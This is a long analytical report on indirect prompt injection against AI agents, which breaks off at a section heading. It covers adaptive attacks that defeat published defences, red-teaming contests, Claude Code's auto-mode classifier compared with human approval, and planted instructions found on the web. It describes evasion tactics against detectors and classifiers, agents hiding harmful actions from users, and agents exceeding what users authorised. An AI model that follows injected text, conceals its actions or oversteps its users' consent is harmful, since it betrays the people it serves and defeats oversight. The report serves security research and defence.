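Researchers who propose a defence often test it only against existing attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed new attacks for each of eight defences. The new attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight.

Three of the defences were detectors: Protect AI's detector, a language model prompted to check texts for injections, and a filter for text with improbable wording. Four others changed the model's input by adding a warning, putting marks around tool outputs, repeating the user's request or paraphrasing the retrieved content. The last trained the model on examples in which it had resisted an injection.

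Zhan and colleagues tested agents that ran on two small models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in 100 cases each. Half of the injected instructions were to take a harmful action, such as making a payment, and half were to find private data and send it to the attacker. With no defence, existing attacks succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. Training as a defence lowered the Vicuna agent's rate to 12%. New attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both agents. Protect AI's detector caught 61% of the existing attacks on each agent, but only 1% of the new ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

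These attackers had complete access to the models and detectors, which an outsider attacking a commercial assistant wouldn't have. The main comparison also leaves out equally strong attacks on undefended agents, so it doesn't show whether the defences gave any protection. It does show that 9% was far too low an estimate for the Llama agent, since stronger attacks succeeded more than half the time even with a defence.

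### Twelve defences in four families

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a broader test of the same kind, which later appeared at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Four of the defences were detectors, and the rest used prompts, training or a hidden check. Some protect against jailbreaks rather than injections. The researchers' attack programs tried an input, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt.

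| Family | Defence | Protects against | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Injection | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Repeating the user's request | Injection | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Injection | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Injection | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI's detector | Injection | Over 90% |
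| Filtering | Prompt Guard | Injection | Over 90% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Injection | Over 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Injection | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Injection | Over 80% |
| Hidden check | MELON | Injection | 95% |

The figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.

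Spotlighting and repetition, two prompting defences, had kept the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks as low as 1%. Repetition emphasises the user's task, but that doesn't help when an injected instruction is disguised as a necessary step in that task. The researchers saw no difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta trained to resist injections, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers compare this to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones. Training gave real protection there only when the attacks kept improving during training, the approach OpenAI later took with GPT-Red.

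PIGuard resisted the attacks better than the other filters, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks with it on. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the completion rate fell from 74% to 39%. Protect AI's detector caused the same drop and stopped fewer attacks. Many successful injections looked like routine company rules, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag more harmless text. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

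The hidden checks rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the retrieved text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the retrieved text probably caused them. Keeping MELON's design secret gave little protection, since attacks designed without any knowledge of it still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for attacks designed with that knowledge.

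The choice of model made more difference than most of the defences. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A search program that could make up to 800 attempts per scenario succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded in every scenario without a defence and in 71% to 99% with one. When the program succeeded against the undefended models, it took a median of 13 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini.

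The researchers conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the results for three of the four models they tested, but spotlighting reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The test used about 80 scenarios, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers expect that an attacker with a larger budget could also reach a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini.

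They left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the scenarios they chose, an injection could not have changed the plan, so the attack would have failed by design.

### People against the same defences

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the program ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

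Most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. The defences had no consistent effect on success rates. With spotlighting, the rate fell from 10.9% to 2.7% for Grok 4 but rose from 28.8% to 43.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each comparison covers a single task, and participants may have worked harder on some challenges than on others, so the increase doesn't prove that spotlighting made Gemini more vulnerable.

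### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan ran a larger contest devoted to indirect injection, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools such as email and shopping, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operated a graphical interface.

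In each scenario, the participant controlled one item that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file. The participant could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for. The agent then had one turn and could make several tool calls in it.

Most scenarios also required concealment, meaning the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then reply to the user with no sign that anything had gone wrong. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user may miss the deadline without learning why. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored its reply.

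This requirement lowers the published success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the requirements for the reply, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 0.5%. Only 23.7% of its harmful actions came with a reply that met the requirements, so it must have carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. That 2% is the more relevant figure for a bank statement that has already left the firm, although an honest reply would at least let the bookkeeper warn the bank.

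Agents with tools were the most vulnerable overall, at 4.82%, followed by agents operating a graphical interface (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Rates varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% in graphical interfaces and 8.9% with tools, while Opus 4.5's was 1.1% and 0.6%.

More capable models were only slightly more robust. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, which could easily arise by chance with 13 models (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The developer's training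 methods therefore seem to matter more than general ability, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link between ability and robustness.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that although every model failed at least once, comparisons like this can still help people choose a model for an agent.

### Attacks that work on other models

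After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. Attacks that had beaten robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 1% against Sonnet 4.5.

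Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models can rely on simpler tricks. Some attacks also worked across many tasks. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. Together, they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

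Because of the one-way pattern, tests that reuse old attacks can make robust models look safer than they would be against someone attacking them specifically. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the whole collection, but only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from people who had beaten Opus 4.5, compared with 344 from people who had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most attacks in a collection like this are ones that robust models were likely to resist. Newer models' scores on Gray Swan's benchmark call for the same caution, since it also reuses attacks from competitions.

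### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

Gray Swan held a larger contest a year earlier, with the UK AI Security Institute as its main sponsor. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, competing for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The contest also included direct attacks, in which the participant played the user, and it had no general concealment requirement.

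According to Gray Swan (2025), at least one attack succeeded against every model in every scenario. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was the most robust, with an attack success rate of 1.47% (1,613 of 110,089 attempts), but those successes still covered all 44 scenarios. Llama 3.3 70B was the least robust, with a rate of 6.49%.

Indirect injections succeeded far more often than direct attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, reports success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The paper's average of 12.7% is much higher than the 3.4% of all attempts that succeeded, so its denominators must be smaller than the number of attempts, and its rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's. The gap is still large enough to suggest that an agent's resistance to hostile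 users is weak evidence that it will resist hostile emails.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the share approached 100% for most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

Capability and robustness were only loosely related here too. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but attacks succeeded against it about as often (2.58%, compared with 2.41% for GPT-4o). Reasoning made little difference. The attack success rate fell from 1.61% to 1.47% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used reasoning, and rose from 4.23% to 4.75% when o3-mini reasoned for longer.

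By the time of the Arena, the best model, Opus 4.5, no longer failed in every scenario. Attackers beat it in 13 of the 37 that counted towards the results. This probably reflects some real progress, but Arena participants had to conceal what they had done, and they made only about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, roughly a ninth of the number made against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

### An email assistant with known defences

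Gray Swan's contests mainly tested models without separate guardrails, while Microsoft's tested an assistant much like the bookkeeper's, protected by several defences. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get the simulated email assistant to send an unauthorised message. Participants could attack only by emailing its mailbox. In the hardest level, the user asked the assistant about a budget, and the attacker had to make it send out a profit forecast from another email.

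The assistant ran on either Phi-3 Medium or GPT-4o mini. Its defence was spotlighting, a commercial text classifier from Microsoft, the internal-state detector TaskTracker, a language model that judged whether an email contained an injection, or all four together. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which steps of each attack had succeeded. They couldn't see the assistant's replies, its system prompt or the exact name of its mail tool.

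Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded in the contest's first phase. Of about 371,000 emails, the assistant retrieved 362,000, and about 180,000 of those got past whatever defence was in use. Of the undetected emails, 7,200 made the assistant use its mail tool, and about 3,000 made it send the right content to the right address.

About 19% of the emails that the defences caught made the assistant use its mail tool, compared with 4% of those they missed. Attackers apparently had to weaken their instructions to avoid detection, so even an imperfect detector can reduce the harm from the emails it misses.

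Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted the share of teams that eventually got past each defence, because success rates per email don't show whether a determined team can do so. In the hardest level with GPT-4o mini, 60% of the teams that tried got past the text classifier, 53% got past spotlighting, 44% got past TaskTracker and 32% got past the language model judge. When the assistant used all the defences together, 17% of teams succeeded. Across all levels, successful teams made an average of 89 attempts before first getting past the classifier and 506 before getting past the judge, though the number varied widely between teams.

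For the second phase, Microsoft improved its detectors, added defensive instructions to the system prompt and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. Participants made another 90,916 attempts, and none succeeded against GPT-4o mini with all the defences combined. The organisers changed many things at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped most.

This seems to conflict with *The Attacker Moves Second*, which found that adding more detectors doesn't solve the problem and that its attacks got past several guardrails at once. But its attack program received the detector's confidence score after every attempt and could use it to measure progress, while Microsoft's participants learned only whether each step had worked. Combining defences clearly made the attack harder under Microsoft's conditions. But the second phase had only two mailbox layouts and one harmful action, so it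 doesn't show that the combination would withstand a better-informed attacker.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran the contest's attacks on newer models that were not used in it, without the surrounding defences. Attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini, 32% against Meta SecAlign and 22.8% against GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On earlier agent benchmarks, GPT-5's rate had been at most 0.2%. Those benchmarks used a few fixed templates, whereas many of the contest emails read like ordinary messages from a colleague.

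### Whether real attackers could do the same

Real attackers usually know much less than the contest participants did. The supplier who writes to the bookkeeper doesn't know what she will ask her assistant, which tools it has or what else is in her mailbox. Arena participants knew most of this. Gray Swan also asked the models' providers to switch off any filters they normally use, and most of the models ran without reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

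That description fits what the participants knew better than what they could do. They had one turn, so they couldn't send a second message based on the agent's response. Many were also inexperienced, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. GPT-Red far outperformed human testers in OpenAI's copy of a public competition, so a skilled attacker with automated tools could exceed the Arena's rates, even with somewhat less information.

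An attacker can also acquire some of the missing knowledge by practising on a commercial assistant, which anyone can subscribe to and connect to a mailbox. The hundreds of failed attempts then happen in the attacker's own account, and the bookkeeper receives only the finished email. If the attacker can't get access to her assistant, attacks developed on a more robust model may still work on it.

Practice only helps an attacker so much, because the attacker still has to guess the user's request and her firm's settings. But participants in Microsoft's contest couldn't see the system prompt or the replies either, and most teams still got past the text classifier in the hardest level.

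The objection is strongest for Zhan and colleagues' attacks, which required a kind of access to the model's internals that developers of closed models don't give outsiders. The objection is weaker for most of the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where the programs worked with text and feedback. That paper follows a convention from cryptography that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows its design and has plenty of computing power. It tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and didn't try to measure how much effort that would take a criminal.

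The effort an attack takes still matters to a developer. A defence that raises the number of attempts from 89 to 506 can't guarantee safety, but it may lead some attackers to look for an easier target. The contests don't show how many real attackers would give up, or how often anyone attacks agents in ordinary use.

### Why a low rate per attempt can mean eventual success

Success rates per email and per team can differ widely. In Microsoft's contest, fewer than 1% of emails succeeded, but 60% of teams eventually beat the text classifier at the hardest level. The rate per email includes the failed attempts that taught teams what to change. An attacker who can test attacks privately and with little effort needs only one that works.

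In the Arena, the number of successful attacks against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. At Opus 4.5's success rate of 0.5%, an attacker would succeed about once in every 200 attempts. Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates from the data, so part of the rise may come from participants reusing an approach that had already worked, and it doesn't mean that they kept discovering new weaknesses at the same pace.

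The results for individual scenarios were much less even. Participants made an average of about 324 attempts per scenario against Opus 4.5. If every attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance, and participants had spread their attempts evenly, the chance of at least one success in a given scenario would have been

1 − 0.995^324 ≈ 80%.

Attacks would then have succeeded in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Some tasks were evidently much easier to attack than others, or attracted much more effort. For the bookkeeper, the average rate matters less than whether her assistant's task is easy to attack. An attacker who doesn't care which firm to rob can look for the easy tasks.

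Attackers also revise attacks that fail. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested this with automated jailbreaks of Claude models. Fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts per model. Attacks that a program revised after each refusal produced 76% of all successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% against Fable 5. There were about a quarter as many of these attempts as template attempts, though each could include several revisions. Most of the other successes came from requests that the program had reworded persuasively once.

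A low success rate during the search for a working injection understates the danger, because an attacker who finds one can reuse it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again. An attacker might need 200 attempts to find an email that hijacks a particular assistant, but could then send the same email to thousands of firms that use it.

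## Human approval compared with an automated checker

An injection that gets past a model's training can still fail if a person or a program checks the resulting action before it runs. The simplest check is to ask the user to approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this by default until August 2026, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. By mid-November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the August change with several comparisons between auto mode and human approval.

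### Approval by habit

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Auto-review, the automatic checker in OpenAI's Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

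In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing the command that starts a script but not what the script would do. Some reports involved both problems.

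*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent also depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or busy they are. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work instead of checking each step. That can catch an agent that gradually strays from its task, but it may be too slow to stop a single command that sends out a password.

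### How auto mode checks an action

In auto mode, ordinary software applies permission rules before the classifier reviews anything. A user or employer can list actions to allow, block or ask about. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that a rule to block an action holds in every mode. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules for allowing actions, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review, but it still applies narrow ones. Claude can read files, and edit most files in the project folder, without further review.

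A scanner then checks tool results, such as web pages and file contents, for text that seems meant to hijack the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning before Claude reads the result. The suspicious text stays in the input, so this protection depends on Claude following the warning.

The remaining actions, mostly shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier, which is another language model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default). It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive tool results, so text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve an action. A similar classifier for the bookkeeper's assistant would receive her request for a summary and the proposed email with a bank statement attached. It could detect the mismatch without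 reading the supplier's email.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flagged before deciding. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But adding it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

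In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes, and Claude might overwrite the project's shared history. Models showed a similar weakness in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email tests, often doing more than their users had authorised.

The classifier refuses some categories of action even if the user asks for them. By default, this covers sending private code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The categories are written in ordinary language, so a refusal still depends on the classifier recognising that an action belongs to one.

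A user can lift most other blocks by naming the exact action. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction to make it was in the user's own message. This keeps users in charge, but it also gives attackers a reason to target them. In February 2026, before auto mode existed, a researcher in an internal exercise tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. Anthropic reports that Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The rule against sending secrets outside now covers such cases, if the classifier recognises them.

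When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. This keeps a hijacked agent from testing the classifier indefinitely and gives the decision to a person when something may be wrong. Anthropic hasn't published figures on how carefully people read these rarer prompts. If Claude Code is running unattended, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues working.

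### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's largest comparison involved 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

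The testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Given the same commands, auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it allowed. By these counts, both missed the command in 110 cases. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, only slightly more than auto mode alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, although people with their own files at stake might have been more careful than testers working on somebody else's. The published results don't include how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode each blocked in this study, so it is unclear whether auto mode's extra protection came with more false alarms.

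Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it had let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

### Flagged sessions and synthetic attacks

Anthropic examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity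 that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions ran longer, the flagged cases of serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. That would reverse the ranking. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The result is encouraging, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

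Apollo Research, a British AI safety research organisation, tested the classifier more aggressively. Over two weeks, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public.

Apollo tested the new version of the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never received. This version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across shared and unshared attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure may slightly overstate the improvement because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the old version had also missed 12% of the unshared attacks, the new one would have missed about 8% of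 them. The improvement therefore seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks, though Apollo hadn't designed these attacks to defeat the new version.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code and Codex against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, which it had withheld from Anthropic, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as theft of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment.

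None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded. Without a checker, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three Claude models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. The Claude models' own resistance therefore accounts for nearly all of their result in auto mode.

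The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. None of the tested models faced an attacker that adapted to its responses, or one as strong as Gray Swan's improved attacker, which later succeeded in every coding scenario against Opus 5 despite an injection detector. Even for attacks like those in the Trajectory Labs test, zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% in similar scenarios.

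The comparison with Codex is also limited because Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser connection, without the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own browser products. It tested the versions available on July 17, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may no longer apply.

Auto-review also differs from auto mode in that Codex runs most actions in a sandbox and Auto-review reviews only requests to go beyond it. In Trębacz and colleagues' example from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After four of these rejections Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

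In OpenAI's synthetic tests, Auto-review rejected 99.3% of injected actions that would have run an attacker's code, stolen secrets or uploaded data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the tests also included deletions and tampering, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed with Auto-review that the actions it allowed weren't serious. In the Trajectory Labs test, switching from full access to Auto-review prevented only about 69% of successful attacks, even though the switch also restored the sandbox. A checker's results on its developer's test cases can be a poor guide to how well it protects an agent in another environment. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security, because testers had misled it into approving commands.

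### A chain of reasonable steps

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a chain of individually reasonable steps could lead Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code. He tested three variants of the attack five times each, and their success rates ranged from 60% to 80%. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, auto mode is a convenience that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and does not guarantee security.

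Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with Rehberger that an agent that might face such attacks needs a sandbox. Willison also pointed out a few runs in which auto mode's classifier allowed the attack, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, and the classifier blocked Claude's command.

Rehberger's result and the Trajectory Labs result can both be true because they involve different kinds of attack. Trajectory Labs used planted instructions to steer the agent towards a harmful action. Theft or fraud usually requires a tool call that doesn't fit the user's request, so the model has a chance to refuse it and the classifier has a chance to block it. In Rehberger's chain, as a reader pointed out to Willison, the agent never followed a malicious instruction. Each action made sense as part of the user's task, and the harm came from material the agent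 had brought in while doing it.

The classifier can't easily notice this because it doesn't see tool results. Anthropic withholds them so that hostile text can't influence the classifier, but this also hides the contents of outside files. The classifier can examine a program that Claude writes, because the program's text is in the tool call, but it has much less information about how that program will interact with files somebody else supplied.

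The percentages also measure different things. The zero successes in 72 scenarios came from a collection of attacks tried against models they weren't designed to target, while Rehberger's 60% to 80% is how often his finished attack worked against the system he had designed it for. His figure is also uncertain because he ran each variant only five times, and three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Even at 15%, the attack would be worth using.

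### How well careful reviewers might do

Anthropic mostly compared auto mode with how people typically approve actions, rather than with how well a careful person could review them. The company acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. When it made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

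A careful reviewer also needs the right information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Injected text leads it to copy the full invoices into a report. When the agent later asks to send the report to the auditor, the tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. An approval prompt that shows only this last step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

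Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when shown a brief description of the action, 43.3% when shown its exact details, and 32.5% when also shown the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2% when the display used the same facts to explain the action's overall effect. This last improvement could easily be due to chance, but the evidence that extra information helps is stronger.

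Review was better with the fullest explanation, but it took longer. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the brief description and 33.2 seconds with the fullest explanation. At the slower pace, 100 prompts a day would take a developer about 55 minutes. The share of legitimate requests that reviewers approved also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared human and automated review directly, using 113 people without professional software experience. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. One group approved every action individually, another relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. Judging from Yan's figures, the people who approved every action stopped about 60% of the excessive ones, while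 automated review stopped about 54%. This difference is small compared with the study's margins of error, but the study shows no sign of the large advantage that auto mode had over Anthropic's testers.

The table compares how well people did in the three studies.

| Reviewers and prompts | Unsafe requests shown to each person | Unsafe requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, ordinary prompts (Anthropic) | One planted in a session | 13.6% |
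| Volunteers, brief description (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Volunteers, overall effect explained (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Non-programmers, prompt for every action (Yan) | 7 of 18 | About 60% |

The tasks and people differed between studies, so the table can't show why the results vary so much. One likely explanation is that unsafe requests were common in the two smaller studies, which gave people a reason to stay alert. Unsafe requests are rare in real work, and Anthropic's study is closer to those conditions. But none of the studies tested experienced developers protecting their own systems with clear information about each action. The 13.6% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for habitual approval, but it doesn't show how much protection careful approval could give.

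A developer could also let the classifier handle routine actions and reserve human approval for a few dangerous ones. Claude Code's permission rules already allow this, and a person who sees three prompts a day might read them properly. In Yan's third group, however, standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, mostly because some actions no longer needed approval, and the share of excessive actions that participants blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action individually. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133.

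## Observation in the field: injected text on the web and incidents in products

In tests and contests, the organisers arrange the attacks, so the results can't show how often an agent encounters a hostile instruction in ordinary use. Researchers have begun to estimate this by searching the web for planted instructions, and security companies publish what their products detect. Incident reports describe how particular agents' protections failed.

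### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). A program looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers grouped similar matches and rejected more than half, including tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages came from 285 hosts, because a site's owner can put the same instruction on every page.

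The researchers added about 3,300 instructions from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected computers. They searched these services specifically for injections, so the added instructions help describe injections but don't show how common they are. The roughly 11,700 pages that Zendel and colleagues cited include these additions, which makes injections look slightly more common than they were in the Common Crawl sample.

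Website operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions in that sample. Another 17.6% were in material that others had supplied for publication, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in users' comments and posts. In the combined collection, about 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the page's code. About 87% were invisible to human visitors if text concealed by its colour, size or position is also counted.

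Many of the instructions had been there for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages and found injections in 65.8% of those from a year earlier. The figure doesn't measure how fast injections are spreading, because the researchers started with pages that had one in October 2025, which left out pages that had already removed theirs.

### What the instructions are for

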